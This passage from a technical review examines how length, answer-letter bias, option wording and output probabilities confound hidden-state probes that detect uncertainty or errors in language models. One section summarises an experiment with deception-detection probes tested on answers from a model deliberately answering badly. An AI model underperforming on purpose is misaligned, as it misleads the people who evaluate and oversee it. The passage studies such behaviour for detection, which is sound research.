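They scaled the directions to length 1 before and after averaging, then made the four resulting directions orthogonal. The uncertainty score measures how far the hidden state at the end of the trace points towards any of the four. To get the U-Lens score, they multiplied this score by the average entropy of the model's token probabilities over the trace.

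Directions made from words might detect only those words. Braun and colleagues tested this by counting the distinct doubt words in each trace. Among responses of similar length, the count had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, depending on the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the directions. About 77% of Gemma's traces contained none of the doubt words, and the U-Lens had an AUROC of 0.686 on those, almost the same as on all traces. So the directions work even when the text contains no doubt words, although they might still detect the model's tendency to write them.

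The directions depend more on length than the combined score does. Alone, they lost 0.041 after length matching, which left them only 0.01 above mean token entropy. The U-Lens does better than either of its parts, but scored well below a linear probe trained on the same benchmark (0.684 against 0.771 in Gemma). It does better than probes transferred to new material, which averaged only 0.591 in Gemma.

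### Adding length without adding content

Matching compares different responses, which may differ in many ways besides length. In an appendix, Braun and colleagues changed the length directly. They took 24 short factual questions, such as what color snow is, and recorded Gemma's answer to each with an empty reasoning trace. They filled the trace with "1, 2, 3, …", up to 20,000 tokens, and followed it with the same answer. At each length, they checked that it was still the model's most probable answer.

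Scores that sum a quantity over tokens, including TokUR, rose steadily. Scores that average over tokens moved towards the value for the counting sequence, which is easy to predict, so a model could appear more confident just because the trace contained a lot of counting. The U-Space score changed modestly and then levelled off, probably because it uses one token position instead of summing or averaging over many.

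This experiment shows which scores depend on length by construction, but not whether the other scores are independent of length in ordinary use. Real traces get longer when the model tries another approach or checks its work, and either could change the hidden state at the end. The experiment also left out Feature-Gaps and the linear probes.

### Grouping, regression and projection

Grouping responses by length works for any score and makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between length and the score. However, AUROC can only be computed for a group that contains both right and wrong answers. Gemma answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a group of 100 has 11 wrong answers on average. Because the wrong responses are mostly long, the groups of short responses will have fewer.

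If a group has only one wrong answer, its AUROC is the share of right answers that the wrong answer outranks. If the score is unrelated to correctness, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Yet weighting by group size gives this AUROC as much influence as that of an equally large group with 40 wrong answers. Weighting by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers would reduce this problem.

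AUROC is undefined for a group with no wrong answers. Dropping such a group means the average describes only the longer responses, while counting it as 0.5 pulls every score towards chance. The problem is worse for the linear probes, because each was tested on fewer than 500 responses from its own benchmark, or about 49 per group.

Regression adjusts for length using all the responses at once. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then subtract the prediction from the score. Althoubi uses ranks instead of raw values. In his data, a low count of hedges such as "maybe" and "wait" identified Qwen3-8B's correct solutions on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.807. After the adjustment, the AUROC fell to 0.474. He concludes that the hedge count was measuring length.

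But dividing the number of hedges by length instead lowered the AUROC only from 0.815 to 0.611, so the conclusion depends partly on the correction. Adjusting by regression can also create a length signal where there was none. For Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the hedge count's AUROC from 0.467, near chance, to 0.148, far below it. This could happen if most of the model's solutions contain no hedges and therefore have tied scores. The regression predicts more hedges in longer solutions, so a long solution with none would be scored as unusually confident. The adjusted score would then rank long solutions as the most likely to be right, although they are more often wrong. Length alone scored 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so reversing the length ranking would score 0.107, which is not far from 0.148.

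Projection instead removes a length direction from the hidden states. One such direction is the average hidden state of long texts minus the average for short texts. As with hedging, it is better to estimate this direction from only right answers or only wrong answers.

Such a test is useful even when a probe transfers well. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number. They trained difference-of-means probes at the last token of the prompt to tell sound descriptions of a method from irrelevant jargon. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another scored 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. When the classes differed only in their numbers, a probe for whether the reported statistics were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56.

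If the sound descriptions were consistently longer or shorter than the jargon, a probe that detected length would also transfer between topics and be of little use for the statistics. Pradhan and Goley instead interpret these two results as a sign that the models represent sound method but not valid numbers. Removing a length direction helps to separate the two explanations.

Both regression and projection can miss a relationship that changes direction. Suppose length takes the values −1, 0 and 1 (short, medium and long) equally often, and one entry of the hidden state equals length squared, so it is 1 for short and long answers and 0 for medium ones. A straight line fitted to that entry has a slope of zero, and the average states of short and long answers are identical, so neither method removes anything. If short answers are often refusals and long ones are often confused, a probe could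 predict errors from length alone and still pass both controls, though grouping would catch it. Vashurin and colleagues found that curved fits did no better than a straight line, but they warn that a line may not be enough for multi-step reasoning.

### When length is part of the signal

All these corrections treat length as a nuisance, but Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026) treat it as a signal of uncertainty in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. They conclude that reasoning training changes how length relates to correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that, on ten benchmarks of knowledge and multiple-choice questions, trace length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 in reasoning models, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 in base models.

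They also found that length correlates strongly, above 0.8, with how often a trace contains the tokens at which the model is least sure what to write next. If a model writes more because it is unsure, matching on length removes part of the uncertainty signal, just as controlling for hedging can. Someone who only wants to flag wrong answers has no reason to discard length, because it is easy to measure. The length-matched score measures what a probe adds beyond a token count.

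Althoubi disputes the role of reasoning training. He measured the AUROC of response length in eight models on MATH-500, where models must produce an answer rather than choose one. It averaged 0.872 in the four models that reasoned at length and 0.878 in the four that did not. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. He had predicted in writing that reasoning models would show the stronger link.

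He attributes this to the answer format. Across all his benchmarks, length scored 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice, a range that includes all of Devic and colleagues' results for reasoning models. Mathematics problems vary widely in difficulty, and solution length varies with that difficulty.

His results show that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training, but they are weaker evidence that such training has no effect. Two of his four non-reasoning models were Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off, so they had received the training. Switching the mode on raised length's AUROC slightly in both, from 0.838 to 0.868 and from 0.854 to 0.865. Devic and colleagues found their difference on knowledge and multiple-choice questions, so his comparison on MATH-500 cannot test it.

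Lucky guesses also complicate the comparison between formats. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets some questions right by guessing, and no measure of its uncertainty can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derives the highest AUROC such a measure can reach. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the chance of guessing correctly, the share of questions it knows is K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and the limit is

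K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

For Gemma 3 12B on GPQA-Diamond, where a is 0.386 and c is 0.25, the limit is 0.735. Some of the gap between formats may therefore come from guessing rather than from how much length varies. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the limit is at least 0.98 for every model, so guessing can explain very little of the gap.

None of these comparisons controls for question difficulty. Among answers to the same question, the relationship can reverse, as in Kirin's logic puzzles, where the conclusion usually came earlier in the wrong answer than in the right one. A long response may therefore mean that the question is hard, while a short response to that question means that the model stopped too soon.

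## Answer letters and option text in multiple-choice tests

One-letter answers to multiple-choice tests contain no hedges and are all the same length. However, a model may favor one letter when it is unsure, and a probe that detects only that letter will then predict errors. The wording of the options can also reveal the right one, even to a reader who never sees the question.

### Where the chosen option and its letter appear

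Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for where in a prompt a model's hidden states encode its choice. They gave Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy. Each prompt contained the question, four options marked (A) to (D) on separate lines, and "Answer: (", which the model continues with a letter.

One study trained a logistic regression to predict whether each answer option was right from the hidden state at the line break after it. The probe did poorly in the early layers and well from the middle layers on. Without retraining, it ranked the options perfectly on a second task, with prompts such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" The right option in that task repeats a word from the question, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the repetition.

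Wong and colleagues sometimes describe the label as the correct option and sometimes as the option the model will choose. The two are usually the same on easy questions, but an uncertainty probe has to detect the cases where they differ.

They then trained a four-way probe to identify the winning option from the tokens after the list. The probe could do this from the middle layers at the line break after the last option, but only from the late layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

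In an ordinary prompt the first option is always A, so this probe could be detecting either the chosen option's place in the list or its letter. To separate the two, they kept the options in order and reassigned the letters at random, so that a list might run C, A, D, B. The probe at the line break still identified the chosen option's place but not its letter, while a probe just before the answer identified the letter but not the place. They conclude that the model first selects an option and then finds its letter.

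They also swapped the text of the options. Suppose the correct answer, "white", is option A in one prompt and option B in another, where it has swapped places with "grey". They copied each option's correctness score, which is the part of the hidden state along the option probe's direction, from the first prompt into the second, either to the option with the same letter or to the option with the same text. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that A becomes as likely as in the first prompt, copying by letter had an effect of 0.75 in Llama and 0.38 in Qwen, while copying by text had an effect of −0.28 in Llama and 0.00 in Qwen.

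Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction is linked to the letter, but a score that measured only whether an option is right would give much the same result. "White" is the right answer in both prompts, so its score is already high in both, and copying that score from one prompt to the other should change very little.

An uncertainty probe could pick up different things at each of these positions:

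| Read-out position | What the hidden state encodes | What could pass for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Line break after an option | Whether that option seems right | The option's wording or place |
| Line break after the last option | The winner's place in the list | A habit of choosing early or late options |
| Just before the answer | The letter the model will write | A habit of choosing one letter |

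The letter is easy to read at the last of these positions. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained probes there to predict which option the model would choose, and many were over 90% accurate.

### How a letter can predict errors

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and found that they favored particular answer letters. On 1,000 questions with right answers split evenly among A, B, C and D, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, was 53.1%. That rose to 68.2% when they moved every right answer to A and fell to 41.2% when they moved every right answer to D.

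A model that favors A might prefer the letter itself or the first position in the list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the letter mattered more. Its accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 5.5 points depending on the letter of the right answer. Shuffling the letters but not the options only lowered this to 5.1, while removing the letters lowered it to 1.0. But llama-30B still clearly preferred certain positions without letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a bias against the first position that hardly changed when he labeled the options with Cyrillic letters or digits.

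The preferred letter also differs between systems. The system tested in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 answers, while the GPT-4.1 models discussed below chose D too rarely. Researchers therefore have to measure the preference in the model they are studying.

To see how such a preference can pass for uncertainty, suppose a model picks A in 70% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. A classifier gives every A a score of 1 and every other letter a score of 0, and we pair each wrong answer with each right one:

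- The wrong answer scores higher in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of pairs.
- The two tie in 0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 40% of pairs, which count as half.

The AUROC is 0.525 + 0.200 = 0.725, although the classifier has no access to the question, the options or the hidden states. Spreading the right answers evenly over the four letters would not prevent this, because the classifier uses the letter the model chose.

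This example is more extreme than llama-30B. Zheng and colleagues report how often llama-30B chose each letter and how accurate it was when each letter was right, and combining those figures gives an AUROC of only about 0.56. A letter preference of that size can't explain a probe score of 0.80, but it could account for much of a score of 0.60.

The data set can make the problem far worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that the source file for GPQA-Diamond always lists the right answer first. If a researcher forgot to shuffle the options, the right answer would always be A, and the letter alone would score 1.

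Questions written by language models can have a milder form of this flaw. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), LLaMA models tended to put the right answer at A on two of three tasks, and nearly all the models tested put it at D too rarely. A probe trained to identify right answers on questions that favour A could score above chance by detecting the letter A.

### Choosing by position when unsure

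A letter preference predicts errors only if it is stronger when the model is wrong. Lee and Son (2026) show how strong this preference can become in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. They asked five models to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error among up to 100 Korean sentences. They tested each of 30 sentences with errors 1,000 times, with different correct sentences around it, in random order. In the easy version the correct sentences were simple, and in the full version they ranged from simple to complex.

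The table gives results for 100 options. "Excess" is the share of answers that fell among the first ten options minus the share of trials in which the error was among those ten.

| Model | Accuracy, easy | Excess, easy | Accuracy, full | Excess, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| A.X 4.0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
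| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

Both versions had 100 options, so the number of options alone can't explain why two of the models favored early ones. Padding the prompts with thousands of irrelevant tokens made little difference for most models, so Lee and Son attribute the main difficulty to telling similar sentences apart. But difficulty doesn't always lead a model to favor early options. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 28% of the full trials without doing so, and A.X 4.0 leaned towards later options.

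These figures imply that at least 67% of HyperCLOVAX-Think's wrong answers in the full version were among the first ten options. If the error was among those ten in about a tenth of the trials, then at most 47% of the model's right answers were among them. Whether an answer was among the first ten would therefore, on its own, predict wrong answers with an AUROC of at least 0.60.

However, position was a poor indicator of finer differences in difficulty. When Lee and Son divided the full trials into harder and easier ones, HyperCLOVAX-Think and EXAONE favored early options in both groups.

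Hiding the question shows what a model does when it has to guess. Ovcharov gave models only the answer options from Ukrainian exams for judges, and Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions. If the model also chose A whenever it didn't know an answer, a probe could detect guesses by detecting A. The probe would be detecting a real consequence of uncertainty, as with hedging and length, but it would fail on a model that guesses D.

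An option's position can also distort the labels used to train a probe. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, took 48 GPQA questions, 12 with the right answer under each letter, and sampled 50 answers to each question with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1.

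The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. The right answers were already evenly spread over the letters before the shuffle, so a fixed preference for some letters should have lowered accuracy about equally before and after. Chance may explain part of the drop, since the 95% intervals for GPT-4.1 mini overlap (0.35 to 0.65 and 0.19 to 0.41).

The majority answer was the same option in all three orders for only 35% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. These figures are more relevant to probes, because a researcher who samples 50 answers in one order and finds that they agree would usually label the question "certain", even if the model would settle on a different option in another order. Sampling across several orders and grouping the answers by content would give a better label.

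Position can't easily explain all agreement among wrong answers, though. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same GPQA question matched from 0.65 to 0.77. Althoubi argues that position bias can't explain the rise because the weights and the prompt stayed the same. That is probably too strong, because Zheng and colleagues found that adding five worked examples to the prompt changed llama-30B's bias against option C into a bias toward it. Such biases therefore depend on the text before the answer, which includes any reasoning trace.

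### What the options reveal without the question

Option text can reveal the right answer whatever order the options appear in. Question writers may make the right option longer or more specific than the wrong ones, or use "none of the above" mostly when it is right. A probe that reads the end of each option can detect any of these patterns. An uncertainty probe can also use these patterns, because a question is easier when its right option stands out.

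Ovcharov measured how much the options reveal in 11,990 exam questions with four options each:

| Method, with the question hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.250 |
| Longest option | 0.278 |
| Always A | 0.289 |
| Option with the most words | 0.301 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.383 |

The meaning of an option is a better clue to the correct answer here than its length, which reveals little. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code will recognise the first as the code's wording without reading the question.

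To separate this from letter habits, Ovcharov put the right option in each of the four places in turn. If a model's answers don't depend on the content, its four accuracies add up to 1 and average 0.25, whichever letter it chooses most often. Any accuracy above that average must come from the text. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.265 above 0.25, while most of the other models stayed within about 0.03 of it.

Removing questions that one model can answer from the options alone does not stop a better model from answering many of the rest that way. Ovcharov dropped those that Haiku usually got right without the question. On the remaining questions, Haiku scored 0.204 from the options alone, but GPT-5.6 scored 0.515. A baseline built from word counts or option length would miss most of the information that the options give away, so a probe could beat it just by recognising plausible legal language.

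The options do not always contain clues. On LEXam, a collection of law exam questions, scores on the same test were at chance. The options there are short references, such as "i and iii", to statements in the question.

Option text may also explain part of the gap that Park and colleagues report between the accuracy of linear probes and the accuracy of a model's own answers. On BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, about half the right answers are "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose that option 13% to 27% of the time and was 60% to 68% accurate. Linear probes trained to find the right option chose "undetermined" 38% to 51% of the time and were 78% to 89% accurate.

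Park and colleagues suggest that the model's bias toward definite answers overrides its own knowledge. However, the probes were trained on BBQ's answers and could have learned how often "undetermined" is right, which the model could not learn. Testing the probes on questions where "undetermined" is an option but rarely correct would help distinguish these explanations.

One way to test whether a probe relies on such cues is to remove the question from the prompt and read the same tokens. If the probe reads the end of an option, putting the question after the options also works, because tokens can't attend to later ones. In both cases the hidden state can't encode whether the option answers the question, so any remaining accuracy comes from the options themselves.

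### Formats that differ between training and test data

Answer format can also matter when a researcher trains a probe on conversation and tests it on multiple-choice responses. An experiment posted on a forum in September 2026, without peer review, examined this for probes that detect deception rather than uncertainty. The author trained the probes on role-play dialogue and tested them on 912 multiple-choice responses, some of which came from a model that was deliberately answering badly.

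The author then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer, and passed both versions through Llama 3.2 3B:

| Hidden states used | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole response | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Average over the last four tokens | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The same change of format raised one score by about 0.21 and lowered the other by 0.19, so the probe was sensitive to format whether it averaged over the whole response or used only the end.

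The fixed sentence removed both the reasoning and the layout, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Each way of averaging also had its own trained probe. Another problem is that the collection a question came from was enough to predict the labels with an AUROC of 0.946.

### Controls for letters and option text

Rotating the options is a good place to start. With four options, a researcher can present each question in four orders, moving every option down one place each time and the last one to the top:

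| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris | Rome | Oslo | Bern |
| 2 | Bern | Paris | Rome | Oslo |
| 3 | Oslo | Bern | Paris | Rome |
| 4 | Rome | Oslo | Bern | Paris |

Across the four orders, each option appears once under each letter, so the letter can't be used to predict which option is right. Zheng and colleagues call this cyclic permutation and correct a model's answers by averaging each option's probability over the four orders.

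As with the paired maths problems, all four versions have to stay together in either the training data or the test data. Rotated versions usually share a label, so splitting them would make a probe look better than it is.

Rotating the options doesn't remove a model's preference for a letter. A model that guesses A will do so in all four orders, so in the earlier example, choosing A would still predict an error. The mix of chosen letters therefore has to be the same among right answers as among wrong ones.

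Discarding answers to achieve this wastes data. If the example has 100 wrong answers, 70 under A and 10 under each other letter, cutting each letter to 10 would leave only 40. Computing the AUROC separately for each letter and averaging the results keeps every answer. Predicting from the letter alone then gives an AUROC of 0.50. As with length matching, this also removes any real uncertainty that the model expresses through its choice of letter.

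Rotating the options also lets researchers compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question using a probe that reads before the answer, because the rotated prompts differ. Difficulty and the set of options stay the same, so neither can explain the probe's success. But the right option's position changes, and if the model favors A, the probe could predict errors by detecting that the right option is at D. The right option's position therefore also needs to be balanced across right and wrong answers.

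Another control is to train the probe on questions the model answered with A, B or C and test it on those answered with D. Every test answer then has the same letter, so the probe can't use the letter to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training with letters and testing with digits is less strict, because the options stay in the same order and a preference for early positions carries over. Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, so an option's letter no longer depended on its position.

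None of these steps removes cues in the wording of the chosen option. To measure those cues, the text-only baseline should include the chosen option's letter and relative length, and the words of all the options. If the options are full statements, a second language model given the options without the question is a stronger baseline.

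## What a probe adds to the model's output probabilities

When a model answers a multiple-choice question with A, it also gives every other letter a probability. It is usually less certain if A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.35 than if A gets 0.95. Unlike length or the answer letter, these output probabilities measure uncertainty directly. A probe that only reproduced them would detect uncertainty but add no information, because the model already computes the probabilities in the same pass as the hidden states.

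One common measure of output confidence is the top probability, which is the probability of the most likely next token. Another is token entropy, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens, which also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 when 50 other tokens split it equally.

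A probe can add information to both measures because they describe the next token rather than the answer. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" has high next-token entropy even though both answers name the same city. A model can also give high probability to the opening "The capital is" while its probability for the city that follows is spread over several names, and the hidden state might already reflect that uncertainty.

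### A probe for the loss on each token

Carmichael measured how much of a probe's signal is output confidence, using Wikipedia articles instead of questions. At each token, the model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. His procedure has four steps:

1. Fit a straight line that predicts the loss from the top probability and the norm (length) of the hidden-state vector.
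2. Label each token by whether its loss is above or below the line.
3. Train a linear probe to predict these labels from a middle layer's hidden state.
4. Correlate the probe's scores with the loss, then compute the partial correlation that controls for top probability and norm.

For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Controlling for the top probability accounted for the whole drop. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

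That average understates what the output probabilities contain, because it leaves out entropy. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its expected loss on a token equals the entropy, so entropy is the natural control. Carmichael added it for three models:

| Model | No control | Top probability and norm | Entropy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.514 | 0.289 | 0.211 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.650 | 0.240 | 0.103 |
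| Pythia 410M | 0.175 | 0.107 | 0.035 |

In Qwen, less than a sixth of the original correlation remained.

As a further control, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the hidden state of the last layer, from which the model computes its output probabilities. When he controlled for this prediction as well as the top probability and norm, GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.140. He concludes that the middle layer holds information that the last-layer predictor does not recover. But the middle-layer probe could also add to an imperfect last-layer predictor if both were noisy estimates of the same quantity.

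### Whether the adjustment is circular

Carmichael removes confidence from the training label and then controls for the same two quantities in the evaluation. This could produce a false signal if the relationship between confidence and loss is curved.

He reports that the fitted loss falls by about 5 as the top probability goes from 0 to 1. Suppose the fitted line is 5.2 − 5p, where p is now the top probability. At p = 0.95 the line predicts a loss of 0.45, but the actual loss is only 0.05 whenever the top token is right. Almost all these tokens therefore fall below the line, so a probe can predict their label from the model's confidence, even though the label was meant to be independent of it. The second adjustment, which uses ranks, may not remove all of this dependence.

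To test for a nonlinear relationship, Carmichael replaced the linear control with a neural network that predicts loss from the same two quantities. GPT-2's partial correlation was 0.319, slightly higher than before, so nonlinearity doesn't explain its signal. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the same change lowered the partial correlation from 0.091 to −0.005. He also fitted the linear control on separate documents, which changed the results for four models by at most 0.017.

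His other checks are less relevant to this worry. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014 on average, but shuffling also breaks the labels' link to confidence. He points out that the procedure does not create a signal everywhere, since a probe trained on web text failed in Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring −0.029. But a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191 on the same kind of web text, so the signal was there and training on web text had failed to find it.

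### Models in which almost nothing survives

| Model | Top probability and norm controlled | Last-layer predictor controlled as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

The controls removed 75.8% of the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B, which implies that it was about 0.38 without them. Reporting only the 0.38 would have made the probe look useful, even though it added almost nothing to the top probability.

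The web-text failure is a reason to be cautious about these low values, since poor training can also produce them. Neural-network probes with tuned settings did a little better than linear ones, but reached at most 0.147 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.172 in Pythia 1.4B.

Carmichael argues that a model's architecture determines whether the signal survives training. His best evidence comes from the Pythia family, whose models share their training data and general recipe. Three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended between 0.100 and 0.106, while six models with other configurations ended between 0.21 and 0.38.

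The outcome also depends on when training stops. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.314 early on, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end, so it would have counted among the models that keep the signal had training stopped at step 64,000. Architecture can't fully explain the outcome, because Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B differ in outcome despite having the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden-state size. Researchers therefore have to test each model separately to measure what a probe adds.

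### Comparing extra catches with a random monitor

A positive partial correlation may still have little practical use. Carmichael flagged the 20% of tokens with the highest probe scores and, separately, the 20% with the lowest confidence. He counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median. In GPT-2, 14.9% of all errors were among the tokens flagged by probe score but not by confidence.

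But any second monitor will catch some errors that the first misses. He calculated that a monitor flagging tokens at random would catch 13.0%. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the figures were 10.8% for the probe and 8.1% for the random monitor.

He reports that the probe alone catches about one in eight errors in question answering, but he did not calculate a random baseline for that task. On medical exam questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was wrong 40% of the time. When the probe and the confidence flags each marked 20% of answers, the probe caught 13.4% of all errors that the confidence flags missed. Perfect confidence flags would catch half the errors, and a random monitor would catch a fifth of the rest, or 10% of all errors. If the confidence flags were no better than chance, a random monitor would catch 16% of all errors beyond those already flagged. The probe's 13.4% lies between these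 limits, so it isn't evidence that the probe does better than a random monitor.

The probe did worst on the errors that are hardest to detect from the model's confidence. Among confident answers to TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, its AUROC for distinguishing false answers from true ones was only 0.50 to 0.57 in three models.

### A fitted baseline and a paired comparison

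*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compares a probe with output confidence on physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. In one problem, the model has to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail is the laboratory's floor area. Each problem has four versions, and in this one the area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer was almost three times as high with 10 m² as with 80 m².

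They called a problem "sensitive" if changing the detail could cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65. A linear probe then predicted this label from the hidden state at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions. They tested the probe on each of the 135 problems after training it on the others, keeping all versions of a problem together.

| Predictor | AUROC |
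|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Fitted token entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine output and prompt measures combined | 0.705 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.651 |

The sensitivity probe beat word counts by 0.11, but its lead over entropy was only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The comparison also favored the probe, because its score of 0.760 was the best result from 28 layers.

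Entropy is called "fitted" here because Mishra and colleagues passed it through a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe, so both benefit from the labels. With a single number as input, logistic regression can change the AUROC only by reversing the ranking, which matters when uncertain cases have lower entropy. Fitting also turns entropy into a probability, so its calibration can be compared with the probe's, and it sets the weights when a baseline combines several numbers.

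Mishra and colleagues tested both predictors on the same problems, so the comparison is paired. They resampled the problems 10,000 times and recorded the difference between the two scores each time. A resample with many easy cases tends to raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared increase. Comparing a separate interval for each predictor ignores the pairing and can hide a real difference.

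Pairing narrowed the interval only slightly with these data, to ±0.11 from the roughly ±0.12 expected if the two scores had varied independently. This suggests that the probe and entropy rank the problems quite differently, which is a reason to combine them. Adding the hidden states to the nine other measures raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). But the nine measures together did worse than entropy alone, probably because of overfitting, and the AUROC with hidden states added is only 0.045 higher than that of entropy alone.

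The results therefore don't show whether the probe adds anything to entropy. If the true difference is 0.033, a similar study would need about 1,400 problems for the interval to exclude zero. The other measures are also mixed. The probe had the better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), but when each predictor wrongly flagged 10% of the stable problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and entropy missed 64%.

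The label may favour entropy, because Mishra and colleagues derived it from output probabilities. It also differs from correctness, since a model can be sensitive and still give the right answer every time. In Kirin's logic puzzles, where the label was correctness, token confidence performed close to chance and the hidden states performed much better.

Fitted entropy can also transfer well. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on output entropy from two well-chosen benchmarks often generalised to eight unfamiliar domains. However, the classifier estimated a model's overall accuracy in each domain, which is easier than ranking individual answers because its errors on single answers can cancel out.

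### Errors in the context that confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report a much larger advantage for probes. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted contexts from clean ones with AUROCs above 0.98 in all five model setups. The best of six measures based on output probabilities scored 0.57 to 0.69.

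The probes and the output probabilities measure different things here. If a model accepts the wrong number and correctly calculates the next step from it, there is no reason for its next-token probabilities to show uncertainty. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states contain information missing from these confidence measures, but that information is about an error in the text rather than the model's uncertainty.

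Much of the probe's signal may also be visible in the words and numbers alone. When Goel and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens in Qwen2.5-3B, before any layer had processed them, a probe scored about 0.91. At that stage no token has received information from another, so the average reflects only which tokens are present, although Goel and colleagues attribute the score to information from tokens that follow the corruption. A word-count classifier would probably do about as well. Some of the errors, such as answers ten times too large, are easy to spot this way.

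Their best evidence against this explanation is that probes trained without any answers that were wrong by one still detected such answers with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. These answers look ordinary, although they may be less round than the right ones.

The comparison also shows why output measures need fitting. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, the highest token entropy in a response scored 0.308, because responses to corrupted contexts had lower entropy. A fitted classifier would reverse the ranking and score 0.692, although Goel and colleagues describe scores below 0.5 as non-predictive. In the two Llama models, the same measure scored exactly 0.500, possibly because it had the same value for every response or because the values were missing.

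The probe scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the corruption would spoil the final answer. The gap between the two highest token probabilities did slightly better in both Llama models, at 0.59 and 0.62.

This comparison has too few cases to support a firm conclusion. A case counted as a failure only if the model was right with the clean context and wrong with the corrupted one. The reported totals imply 86 problems per model, and the models solved at most 31% of them with the clean context, so no model had more than 27 failures, and the reasoning version had no more than 11. The remaining cases include problems the model still got right and many it got wrong with both contexts. The probe may therefore still carry information about wrong answers, despite its near-chance scores.

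### Training a probe to predict semantic entropy

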